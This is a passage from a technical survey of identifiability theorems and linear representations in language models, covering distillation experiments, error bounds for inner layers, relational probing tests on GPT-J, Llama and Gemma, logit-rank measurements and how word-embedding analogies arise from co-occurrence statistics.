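The students trained with the KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, but a linear probe for the attributes did little better than the 3% expected from guessing. The students trained on logits kept most of the attribute information that a probe could recover from the teacher. Representational similarity followed the same pattern. On a synthetic task with seven classes, the mean canonical correlation was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the others, although both groups classified 99.9% of the inputs correctly. On CIFAR-100, which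 has 100 classes of photographs, the correlation was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others.

The experiment does not fully separate the choice of measure from the quality of the fit. On SUB and on the synthetic task, the students trained on logits ended up closer to their teachers than the KL students did, even in KL divergence. Some of the KL students' loss of concepts may therefore come from less successful training, and a fairer test would compare students with equal KL divergence from their teachers. The teachers had also learned the attributes from labels, whereas interpretability researchers usually look for concepts that nobody trained the model to represent.

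Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. In a language model, almost every token is improbable in a given context, so training a student on logits would mostly fit the logits of tokens that hardly ever occur. If the teacher's logits for those tokens are mostly noise, the student learns to reproduce the noise. Ordinary pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which controls the KL divergence but not the logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the dynamics of early training, contributes when separately trained models do have linearly related representations.

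### Inner layers

The theorems do not cover inner layers, because many different computations can lead from an inner layer to the same output. Nelson and colleagues limit the possible computations by assuming that the layers between the inner layer and the output hardly change distances.

Write z(x) for the vector at an inner layer and φ for the function that the remaining layers compute, so that the output is φ(z(x)). If a second network has the same outputs, then φ(z(x)) = φ̃(z̃(x)), and therefore

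z̃(x) = φ̃⁻¹(φ(z(x))).

Suppose that φ and φ̃ change the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Going through φ and back through φ̃⁻¹ then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², or 1 + 2L + L². A map that preserves distances exactly is a rigid motion, which means a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. A theorem from geometry states that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion. It follows that some rigid motion takes every z(x) to within

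ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

of z̃(x), where Δ is the diameter of the set of inner vectors and c depends only on their dimension. The proof also assumes that φ is smooth, that it never sends two inner vectors to the same output, and that the inner vectors fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

If ε is small enough, linear properties carry over from the first network to the second. A linear probe that separates two sets of texts in the first network has a counterpart in the second, provided that every text lies farther than ε from the boundary. Parallel steps stay nearly parallel if they are much longer than 2ε, since each end of a step can move by up to ε. Angles and lengths also stay approximately the same, which the theorems for the last layer do not guarantee.

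The guarantee is very weak. The constant c is about 18.8 in three dimensions and larger in higher dimensions. No probe's boundary can be more than Δ/2 from every text on both sides, so the bound is useful for a probe only if ε is below Δ/2. In three dimensions, this requires L to be below about 0.00035, so the remaining layers may change distances by at most 0.035%. Two networks may differ by much less than the bound, but the theorem does not show that they do.

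Transformers raise further difficulties:

- A model with a finite context window has finitely many contexts, and a finite set of two or more points is never convex.
- Later layers also use the inner vectors of earlier tokens, so the output is not a function of one token's inner vector. One would have to treat the vectors of all the tokens in a context together.
- Equal predictions determine the last layer only up to an invertible matrix, which can stretch distances. The inner layers of two networks would then be related by a nearly linear map and not by a nearly rigid one. That is enough for linear properties, but not for angles.

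The assumption about distances is also more restrictive than it looks. A standard transformer's inner and last layers have the same width, so the geometric theorem applies to φ itself and implies that φ is close to a rigid motion. The assumption therefore holds only if the inner vectors are close to a rotated and shifted copy of the last layer's.

Nelson and colleagues note that the condition on distances is hard to test in practice. In small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, they could control it through the activation function. Pairs of networks trained on handwritten digits had more similar inner representations when the decoder distorted distances less. They also compared two training runs of the language model Pythia-160M to test the linear relation that Roeder and colleagues' theorem predicts for the last layer. The best linear map left an average error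 of 13% of the diameter of the representations, and the best rigid motion left 15%. They call this excellent alignment, but the corresponding linear errors for their image autoencoders were only 4% and 5%.

### What a perfect predictor can still hide

Even in a perfect next-token predictor, the hidden state can vary freely outside the effective subspaces. This is harmless if the model only predicts tokens, but some recent systems feed the hidden state back into the network for several steps before producing a token.

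Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs a hidden state with two parts. The first contains everything needed for the best possible next-token prediction. The second takes a random step each time a token arrives, but the unembeddings ignore it, so the next-token loss is optimal. Future hidden states are then predicted by applying a function repeatedly to its own output. This function predicts the first part as well as a linear map can and leaves the second unchanged, because the random steps are unpredictable. The expected squared error in the second part therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

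## What do tests on trained models find?

The identifiability theorems establish which linear properties equivalent models share, but only experiments can show whether a trained model has them. Most of the direct tests concern relational linearity, which relates the embedding of a text to the embedding of the same text followed by a question. It holds when multiplying the first embedding by a matrix and adding an offset gives the part of the second that determines the reply.

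### Estimating a relation from derivatives

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) ran tests with facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". When a transformer processes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a vector for the name at each layer, and a last-layer vector from which it predicts "trumpet". They asked whether multiplying the name's vector by a matrix and adding an offset could approximate the vector used for the prediction. They took the name's vector from an intermediate layer, whereas the theorems concern only last-layer embeddings.

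To find the matrix, they used the Jacobian, which lists how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. If F is the function that the network computes and J is its Jacobian at a subject s₁, then for subjects near s₁

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J(s − s₁).

This has the required form, with matrix J and offset F(s₁) − J s₁. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the matrices and offsets of eight subjects.

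The earlier two-coordinate example, in which a question turned (f1, f2) into (f1², 2f1 − 1), shows the effect of averaging. With one context at f1 = 1 and another at f1 = 3, the average matrix is [[4, 0], [2, 0]] and the average offset is (−5, −1). The averaged map gives the second coordinate exactly, as 2f1 − 1. It approximates the first as 4f1 − 5, which gives 3 instead of 4 at f1 = 2 and 15 instead of 25 at f1 = 5.

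The averaged Jacobian understated how much the output changes in real networks, so the approximation multiplies it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. The tests covered 47 relations with more than 10,000 subject–object pairs, keeping only the pairs that the model completed correctly. The main score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the approximation and the full network have the same most probable next token. For 48% of the relations, the approximation was faithful for a majority of subjects. It failed on some other relations that the full model performed well on. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation.

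They also checked whether the network uses what the matrix extracts. They inverted the matrix to compute edits, such as a change to the vector for "Miles Davis" that should make the model predict "guitar". These edits worked best for the relations with high faithfulness (correlation 0.84), which a purely descriptive fit would not explain.

The accuracy of the approximation depended heavily on the layer. For "plays the sport of", it worked between layers 7 and 17 of GPT-J and then broke down. When Hernandez and colleagues deleted those words from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name, the approximation kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late layers discard information about the subject and keep information that helps predict the next token. This matches the condition in the theorem on relational linearity, which covers only answers that depend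 on the part of f(s) that affects the next token. If the next token is the sport, the log-ratios after the name already contain the answer.

### Why some relations pass

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for the fathers of famous people. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relations. For each type of subject, they averaged Jacobians over other subjects of that type in the neutral prompt "… is known for". They applied the result to a subject's vector and recorded how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked. Across 28 relations, this rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Faithfulness therefore tends to be higher for relations whose answers already rank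 highly under the neutral prompt. Such high rankings are also more common when the subject and object often appear together in the training text.

A high score can also mean very little. The test compares only first tokens, and the model began 54 of its 91 answers about where people studied with the token "University". Similarly, a relation between first names and genders has only two possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling constant using the same subjects they scored, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

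### Probes fitted to the model's own replies

A test that compares only the most probable token checks the weak form of relational probing. Valer and colleagues tested the strong form, in which the probe must reproduce the model's probabilities. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers, 4,096 coordinates) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers, 2,304 coordinates).

They collected four sets of sentences and a question for each:

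- What language is the sentence in? (9,542 sentences in 20 languages)
- Is it in the past, present or future tense? (10,000 English sentences)
- Does it express an opinion or a fact? (8,090 sentences in five languages)
- Is it true? (9,123 English statements)

For every sentence, they recorded the model's probabilities for the permitted replies. In a separate run without the question, they recorded the model's vector for the sentence. They trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities from the vector by minimising the KL divergence. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe after shuffling the vectors among the sentences.

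The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The split is essential because a two-reply probe on Llama could fit 4,097 sentences whatever the replies were, and the training sets were not much larger, at about 6,500 to 8,000 sentences.

The table gives the results at the middle layer of each model. F1, a classification accuracy score between 0 and 1, here measures agreement with the model's most probable reply. The collapse score is close to 1 when a model gives nearly the same reply to every sentence.

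| Model and question | Collapse score | F1, probe | F1, baseline | KL, probe | KL, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Llama, opinion or fact | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Llama, truth | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 2.19 | 6.16 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
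| Gemma, opinion or fact | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, truth | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

For Llama, the probe came close to the model's probabilities on all four questions. For Gemma, the probe usually identified the most probable reply about tense and truth but matched the probabilities less closely, so the weak form held better than the strong one. On opinions and facts, Gemma gave almost the same reply every time, and the probe did no better than the baseline. On language, the probe clearly beat the baseline but remained far from Gemma's probabilities. Gemma also did poorly on the task itself, with an F1 of 0.59 against the true labels, compared with 0.97 for Llama.

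Even the best of these results do not show that the log-ratios are nearly linear, because a divergence of 0.02 still allows large errors in the ratio between two improbable replies.

Valer and colleagues also adapted the Jacobian method to their questions. On Gemma's replies about tense, it reached an F1 of only 0.48, but on truth it slightly outperformed the probe, with an F1 of 0.92 and a divergence of 0.10. The comparison is not quite fair to either method, because the Jacobian method used five example sentences where the probe used thousands, and it required a different prompt, which changed the replies. With that prompt, Gemma tended to identify the language as Arabic or Swahili.

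### Layers, paraphrases and word order

In Llama, probes for language and tense did well from the early layers on, while those for truth and for opinion or fact improved up to the middle layers. The divergence often rose again in Llama's last layers, though not enough to affect F1 much, and it always rose in Gemma's. These rises matter because the theorems apply only to the last layer. For tense, Valer and colleagues report last-layer divergences of about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. These are the same as the middle-layer values, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in Gemma's last layers.

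Changing the wording had a modest effect on Llama. F1 at the middle layer stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 whether the permitted replies about truth were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". Asking about the language in Italian instead of English lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.90. Gemma was more sensitive. Asking in Italian or Spanish lowered its F1 from 0.62 to 0.51, and the choice of replies about truth made a larger difference in its early layers. Each wording had its own probe, so these results show only that a probe can predict the replies to each version about equally well. To be paraphrases in Marconato and colleagues' sense, the versions would need proportional log-ratios, which these results do not establish.

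The experiment also changed the order of the text. In the definition of relational linearity, the question follows the context. Valer and colleagues instead put the instruction first, then the sentence, then a cue such as "Truthfulness:", because this gave clearer replies. They note that their results may not hold for the original order. The order affects a transformer's computation because, when the question comes first, the network can take it into account while processing the sentence.

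The theorem still holds after the change. Its proof requires only that the sentence alone and the longer text both be contexts, so that the same matrix A relates the two models' embeddings of each. The sentence can appear anywhere in the longer text.

### What the comparison of Llama and Gemma can show

Llama and Gemma differ in how linearly they represent the language of a text. The theorems allow one model to have a linear property that the other lacks, because the two have different vocabularies and make different predictions. Testing the theorems' claim that models share linear properties requires two models that make nearly the same predictions, as some of the students and teachers in Nielsen and colleagues' distillation experiments did. Tests on single models check only whether a given model has a linear property.

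Tests on trained models can answer this question only for the contexts they sample. Valer and colleagues used sentences of at most 250 characters that suited the question.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that a probe can fail badly outside the contexts used to fit it. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, each followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, and recorded the model's vectors at the answer. They trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and it worked on new questions. But after a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers, the probe classified the non-factual answers as factual.

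They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe more robust. Then they inserted a prewritten conversation about whether the model was conscious. The probe still classified general questions correctly, but its classifications reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The same happened with questions about chakras after a conversation in which the model ended up describing itself as a god.

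The model's answers had also changed. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A relational probe, which predicts the model's replies instead of the facts, might therefore have kept working. But the robust probe did not just track the replies, because it was trained to predict the facts even on opposite day, when the model's accuracy was only 12%.

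The experiment shows that a probe's success on short, isolated questions is weak evidence about other contexts. It does not rule out a single probe that identifies factual answers in all these settings, because the training data contained no long conversations and different weights might have fitted all of them. Lampinen and colleagues found much smaller changes after explicitly fictional stories, and little change in a 4-billion-parameter version of the model. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the probe's classifications switched back and forth with the role. They also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

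### A test that uses only the outputs

Researchers can also look for linear structure without examining a network's vectors. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) built large tables of the kind that defines logit rank, with one row for each beginning of a text and one block of columns for each continuation. The entries are the log-probabilities of the next token after the beginning followed by the continuation, shifted so that they average to zero. If a linear combination of rows is nearly zero, those beginnings are linearly related in all the predictions that the table covers.

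The tests used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, each continuation 50 tokens long. The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α). On Wikipedia text, α was between 0.54 and 0.57 for five trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. α was 0.37 for an untrained version of OLMo-1B.

If α is greater than 1/2, a fixed rank is enough to approximate a table of any size to a given relative error, but if α is below 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the table. This is because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the r-th, and the sum of i^(−2α) over all i is finite only when α is greater than 1/2.

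The trained models are only slightly above the threshold. If the power law is exact, the relative error shrinks like r^(1/2 − α). With α = 0.56, halving the error requires a rank about 100,000 times as high. The approximation is much better than for an untrained network, but the result does not mean that a few hundred dimensions capture nearly everything.

In a more practical test, Golowich and colleagues generated text. They expressed the predictions after a target prompt as a weighted sum of the predictions after unrelated prompts. They then generated 15 tokens using only the unrelated prompts, combining their scores at each step with the same weights. Over the 15 tokens, the KL divergence from OLMo-1B's real predictions after the target prompt totaled 2.85, compared with 6.46 for a late training checkpoint of the same model. The total was still only 4.95 when they shuffled the tokens of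 the unrelated prompts and the continuations into nonsense. It rose to 10.79 when they chose the weights from the immediate next-token predictions alone, because linear relations between those predictions need not hold further into the text.

The earlier example with two sentences, each in English or Italian, shows how this table differs from the one that determines effective complexity. In that example, the embedding was (a, b), where a and b stand for the languages of the two sentences. The reply depended on the product ab, so no linear probe could compute it from the embedding. A table that also includes the predictions after the question has four independent columns (a, b, ab and a constant), and the reply is a linear function of the corresponding four-dimensional state.

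In general, a distribution of logit rank d has a d-dimensional state, and each new token multiplies that state by a matrix. Every question is therefore relationally linear in the state. But the state is a property of the distribution, and a network's last-layer embedding need not contain it, because the embedding only has to determine the next token.

For every pair of trained models, the linear relations between beginnings in their tables also overlapped far more than randomly chosen relations would. The identifiability theorems do not predict this overlap, because the models have different distributions.

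### Representations that are not linear

A linear probe can fail even when a representation is linear. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When researchers instead trained probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than piece color.

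Researchers found circles of days and months in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and these are harder to explain in this way. If the days are equally spaced, each step from one day to the next is turned about 51 degrees from the step before it. No two of the seven steps are parallel, so no single direction stands for "one day later". But the same rotation takes every day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that concepts are directions, but not necessarily to relational linearity.

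Concentric codes are less compatible with linear methods. Lee and colleagues cite work on gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network, that found token positions represented in shells around a common center. A linear probe cannot separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it. Every inner point is a weighted average of outer points, so a probe that gives all the outer points a positive score also gives the inner points one. An invertible matrix can stretch the shells but cannot make them linearly separable, so no linearly equivalent network would have a probe that separates them.

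In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the representations of the numbers used in two-digit addition form spirals in the last layer, where the identifiability theorems apply. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have found non-linear representations most often in the last layer, whereas linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

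## Does sharing explain why linear representations are common?

Marconato and colleagues propose identifiability as a possible explanation of why researchers find linear properties in so many language models. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable models trained on the same text learn the same distribution.
2. A given linear property holds in all models with that distribution or in none of them.
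3. Researchers have observed the property in one such model.
4. Therefore, all such models have it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the questions are how much it explains and whether the premises are true.

### Explaining agreement and explaining occurrence

The argument explains why models agree with each other, but not why the first model has the property, because premise 3 assumes that it does.

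If premises 1 and 2 hold, finding parallel steps in one of ten models implies that the other nine have them too. The ten findings are therefore not independent evidence, and only one fact needs explaining.

Sharing also doesn't explain why straight lines should be more common than curves. Linearly equivalent models share curved patterns too, such as months on an ellipse, so sharing would make curved patterns just as widespread as linear ones.

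Marconato and colleagues therefore make claims only about the ubiquity of linear properties. They leave it to future work to prove why and how these properties emerge, "if they do at all", and point to a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues that addresses how such properties arise by making assumptions about hidden variables behind text.

### Do capable models learn the same distribution?

Premise 1 holds in the ideal case that Nelson and colleagues describe as perfect optimization on infinite data. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far real models are from this ideal. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to 10,000 texts to estimate the KL divergence between models.

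| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, trained with different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 (median) |

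The texts have an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte, so two models of different types typically differ by three times that amount. Even the smallest value in the table is far from zero. The texts average 972 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte adds up to 97 bits over a text, which is more than enough to tell which of two models generated it.

Some of these differences come from the training data, the model's capacity or later training, but others remain when all three are the same. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, when the models were starting to use context, the runs' predictions moved sharply apart, although every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the predictions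 slowly moved closer together. This happened faster for the larger models, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training.

The runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On infrequent tokens, they ended further apart than they had started. This casts some doubt on premise 1, because research on linear structure is mostly about content words such as "luckiest" or the names of capitals. But 410 million parameters is small for a language model, and the trend with size suggests that larger models agree better.

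Models with different tokenizers do not even assign probabilities to the same set of tokens, so for them premise 1 is false as stated.

### Do models need to share the whole distribution?

The best reply to these objections is that two models can both have a linear property if they share only the regularity that corresponds to it. Parallel steps in the effective subspace N require the log-ratio of "easiest" to "easy" to be proportional to that of "luckiest" to "lucky" across all contexts. Suppose that, after some context, both log-ratios are 2 in one model and 0.5 in another. The models disagree considerably about superlatives, but if the two log-ratios within each model are also equal in every other context, both models have the parallelogram within N.

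Premise 1 then becomes the weaker claim that capable models learn the same regularity. Each model now has the property because its own predictions follow the regularity, not because it is equivalent to another model with the property. The observation in premise 3 only shows that a model can learn the regularity. This argument partly explains why the property occurs, but it leaves open why text has the regularity and why models learn it. It applies only to properties that correspond exactly to a pattern in the probabilities. An approximate pattern may not be enough, for the same reason that a small KL divergence between models is not enough.

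*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides indirect evidence for the weaker claim. It covers ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks. For each model, Picozzi measured the distances between its next-token distributions after different contexts, then checked whether two models ranked the pairs of contexts by distance in the same order. The rank correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models with the same tokenizer gave substantially different probabilities after individual contexts, but these differences had little effect on the ranking.

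The average correlation was only 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors. A lower value is expected because equivalent models need not share distances. A ranking of distances is not a linear property, but Picozzi also trained linear probes to recognize eight semantic categories. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 72% within a single model and 12.5% for guessing.

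The original argument is harder to apply to word-embedding models, which also have linear regularities. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other, and they have no next-token distribution to share with a language model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found similar arrangements of months, years and US states in word embeddings and in large language models.

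These arrangements do not depend on every detail of the statistics. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the entries for pairs of months from the co-occurrence statistics of English Wikipedia. Word embeddings computed from the remaining statistics still placed the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) They also cite a 2020 study in which analogies based on word pairs such as king and queen still worked after researchers removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair. Models can therefore differ in many of their statistics and still have the same geometry.

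Even if regularities in text explain the linear structure of both word embeddings and language models, the identifiability theorems are still useful. They show that a next-token predictor whose predictions follow the regularity must also represent the words with parallel steps, at least within N.

### How good are the observations?

Premise 2 has been proved only for last-layer properties that concern the effective subspaces. Many published findings come from middle layers, where the premise is an assumption. Researchers can retest the same property at the last layer, but they may find that models differ, as Llama and Gemma did when Valer and colleagues tested them on tense.

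The evidence for premise 3 may suffer from selection bias, because researchers may be more likely to publish a linear direction than a failed search for one. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists 11 studies with examples that support the linear representation hypothesis and six with counterexamples. More than 30 others use the hypothesis to justify methods such as linear probes and steering vectors. Whether a linear probe succeeds or fails, its result can't show that a model represents a property as a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that a non-linear alternative might have described the representation better in cases where nobody tried one.

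Some studies report failures to find linear representations. Park and colleagues found directions in LLaMA-2 for gender, translation and several other concepts, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

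Selection makes linear properties look more common than they are, but it does not undermine the argument for any particular property, because premise 3 requires only one genuine observation. Studies that fix a list of relations in advance give a better idea of how common linearity is. In the test by Hernandez and colleagues, about half of the 47 relations passed. This suggests that linear relations are common but not universal, although the list was not a random sample of everything a model represents.

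### The puzzle of parallel steps in plots

Going beyond their theorems, Marconato and colleagues also consider the hypothesis that only properties shared by all equivalent models should appear in every network. Suppose some equivalent models have a property and others lack it. If training favors neither group, researchers should find the property in only some networks.

Principal-component plots repeatedly show parallel steps in the full vectors, while the general theorem guarantees them only within N. This seems to be a counterexample, but the two examples that Marconato and colleagues cite are not clear ones. One plots word2vec vectors, which do not come from a next-token predictor. The other shows a language model's vectors for true and false statements, which Lee and colleagues list among the findings from intermediate layers. A strict test would use last-layer vectors.

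Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that developers happen to choose a dimension d for which the diversity condition holds, which makes parallel steps in the full space a shared property. The second is that the training algorithm or the architecture favors some of the equivalent models over others.

Diversity alone does not explain why steps are nearly parallel in real networks, where log-ratios are only approximately proportional. In the three-dimensional version of the four-word model, the superlative steps were (0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, −5), and the third coordinate of every embedding was 0. Suppose instead that this coordinate varies between −0.001 and 0.001, independently of the other two. The model is then diverse, and the log-ratios of the two word pairs differ by at most 0.01, but the steps still point 157 degrees apart. Explaining nearly parallel steps requires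 that the embeddings vary substantially in every direction in which the unembeddings do.

For plots of embeddings, the unembeddings must instead vary enough in every direction. The evidence that they do is mixed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix fall almost to zero around the 755th of 768, so the unembeddings hardly vary in about a dozen directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that such directions account for a substantial part of the length of a model's internal vectors. Principal-component analysis subtracts the average vector first, so this part would spoil a plot only if it varied a lot between texts.

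Directions with small singular values can still be important, however. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced each hidden state's component along them with its average. On average, this changed the predictions several times as much as random changes of the same length. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along these directions, but the few most probable tokens often differ along them. The directions therefore belong to the effective subspaces, which supports the first explanation.

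There is also evidence for the second. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that write almost entirely to directions the unembeddings hardly use. These neurons still affect the output because the final normalization rescales the whole vector. Adding length in an unused direction shrinks the rest of the normalized vector, which brings the scores closer together and makes the predicted probabilities more even. With RMSNorm, every normalized vector has the same length. For fixed unembeddings, the predictions determine the part of the embedding that affects the scores, and therefore also the length of the unused part. The architecture removes some of the freedom that the general theorem allows.

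Training may also limit the unused part of the unembeddings. The gradient of the loss with respect to g(y) is a weighted sum of embeddings, so it has no component perpendicular to all of them. Gradient descent alone would leave an unembedding's component in such a direction at its initial value. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually remove it. In the four-word example, weight decay would reduce the 5 and −5 to 0, making the steps parallel. This reasoning is only approximate for optimizers that rescale each coordinate separately, and it does not cover models that use the same vectors for input and output tokens. More generally, Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger models' inductive biases, or tendencies to learn some solutions over others, may make representations more similar.

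One could separate the two explanations by measuring, in a model with parallel steps in its last layer, how much the embeddings vary in each direction in which the unembeddings vary. If the embeddings vary substantially in all of these directions, diversity is enough to explain the parallel steps. If they hardly vary in some directions and the steps are parallel in those directions too, training or architecture must be responsible. Xu's results show that singular values alone cannot identify the unused directions, so one would also have to replace the embeddings' components along the directions that seem unused and check that the predictions stay the same.

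Researchers could run a more decisive, controlled experiment by training models with more than k coordinates on an artificial language of known effective complexity k. A model that learned this language exactly could not be diverse, so diversity could not explain any parallel steps outside N. Researchers could then repeat the experiment without weight decay, or with a different kind of normalization, to see which of them matters. Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on artificial languages with known probabilities and compared the geometry of their predictions, but did not look for parallel steps.

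## Why would a model represent a concept linearly in the first place?

Two differences between unembeddings are parallel within the effective subspace N exactly when the corresponding log-ratios are proportional in every context. An explanation of linear structure can therefore start from the text and show why its log-ratios are proportional. Any model that learns the distribution of the text must then have the linear structure. Alternatively, an explanation can start from training and show why it produces linear structure that the text doesn't require. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to ask whether another model with the same predictions could lack the structure.

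### Independent attributes lead to parallelograms

The oldest explanations concern word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which are learned from how often words occur near each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) the probability of word i. The ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) is 1 if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. These methods produce word vectors whose dot products approximate the PMI.

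*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions on co-occurrence under which such vectors form parallel steps. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the steps from the idea that several words together can paraphrase another word, and identifies the error terms. To explain why text would have the required regularity, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of binary attributes, such as male or female and royal or not. It assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the ratio for two words is a product with one factor per attribute.

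Suppose the gender factor is 1.5 when two words have the same gender and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose also that the royalty factor is 1.2 when both words are royal or neither is, and 0.8 otherwise. The word "she" is female and not royal, so its ratios are as follows:

| Word | Ratio for co-occurrence with "she" | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.18 |
| king | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.92 |
| woman | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 0.59 |
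| man | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | −0.51 |

The PMI is 1.10 higher for "queen" than for "king", and also 1.10 higher for "woman" than for "man", because the royalty factor cancels within each pair. The ratios themselves differ by 0.8 in the first pair and 1.2 in the second, so the two differences are equal only after taking logarithms.

The same cancellation occurs with any other word in place of "she". If the dot products equal the PMI exactly, the vector

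u = v(queen) − v(king) − v(woman) + v(man)

is therefore perpendicular to every word's vector. Since u is a combination of word vectors, it is also perpendicular to itself, so it must be zero. The four words form a parallelogram.

Korchinski and colleagues tested the model on co-occurrence statistics from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from logarithms completed more analogies correctly than vectors built from the ratios themselves, as the model predicts.

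The model also explains why analogies still work when researchers delete the word pairs that illustrate them. With 20 attributes and a word for every combination, the vocabulary has about a million words. Each word has only one counterpart that differs from it in gender alone, so deleting these pairs removes one entry from each row of the PMI table. This shifts the table's eigenvalues by at most about a thousand, while the eigenvalues that encode the attributes are on the order of a million. Real vocabularies contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, but in a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words and added noise. They acknowledge that the model does not fit ambiguous words such as "bank" or attributes arranged in hierarchies.

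This account needs an adjustment for next-token predictors because their log-ratios depend on how common each word is, which PMI corrects for. Suppose "king" is five times as common as "queen", while "man" is twice as common as "woman". Even if gender affects both pairs equally, their log-ratios differ by log 2.5, or about 0.92, in every context. The log-ratios are therefore not proportional, so the steps are not strictly parallel in N. A bias in the output layer can absorb this constant, making the steps between the weight vectors w(y) equal, provided that the last-layer vectors h(x) vary in every direction.

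### Smooth variation leads to circles and curves

Some attributes, such as the time of year, vary continuously. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on the number of months between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they co-occur.

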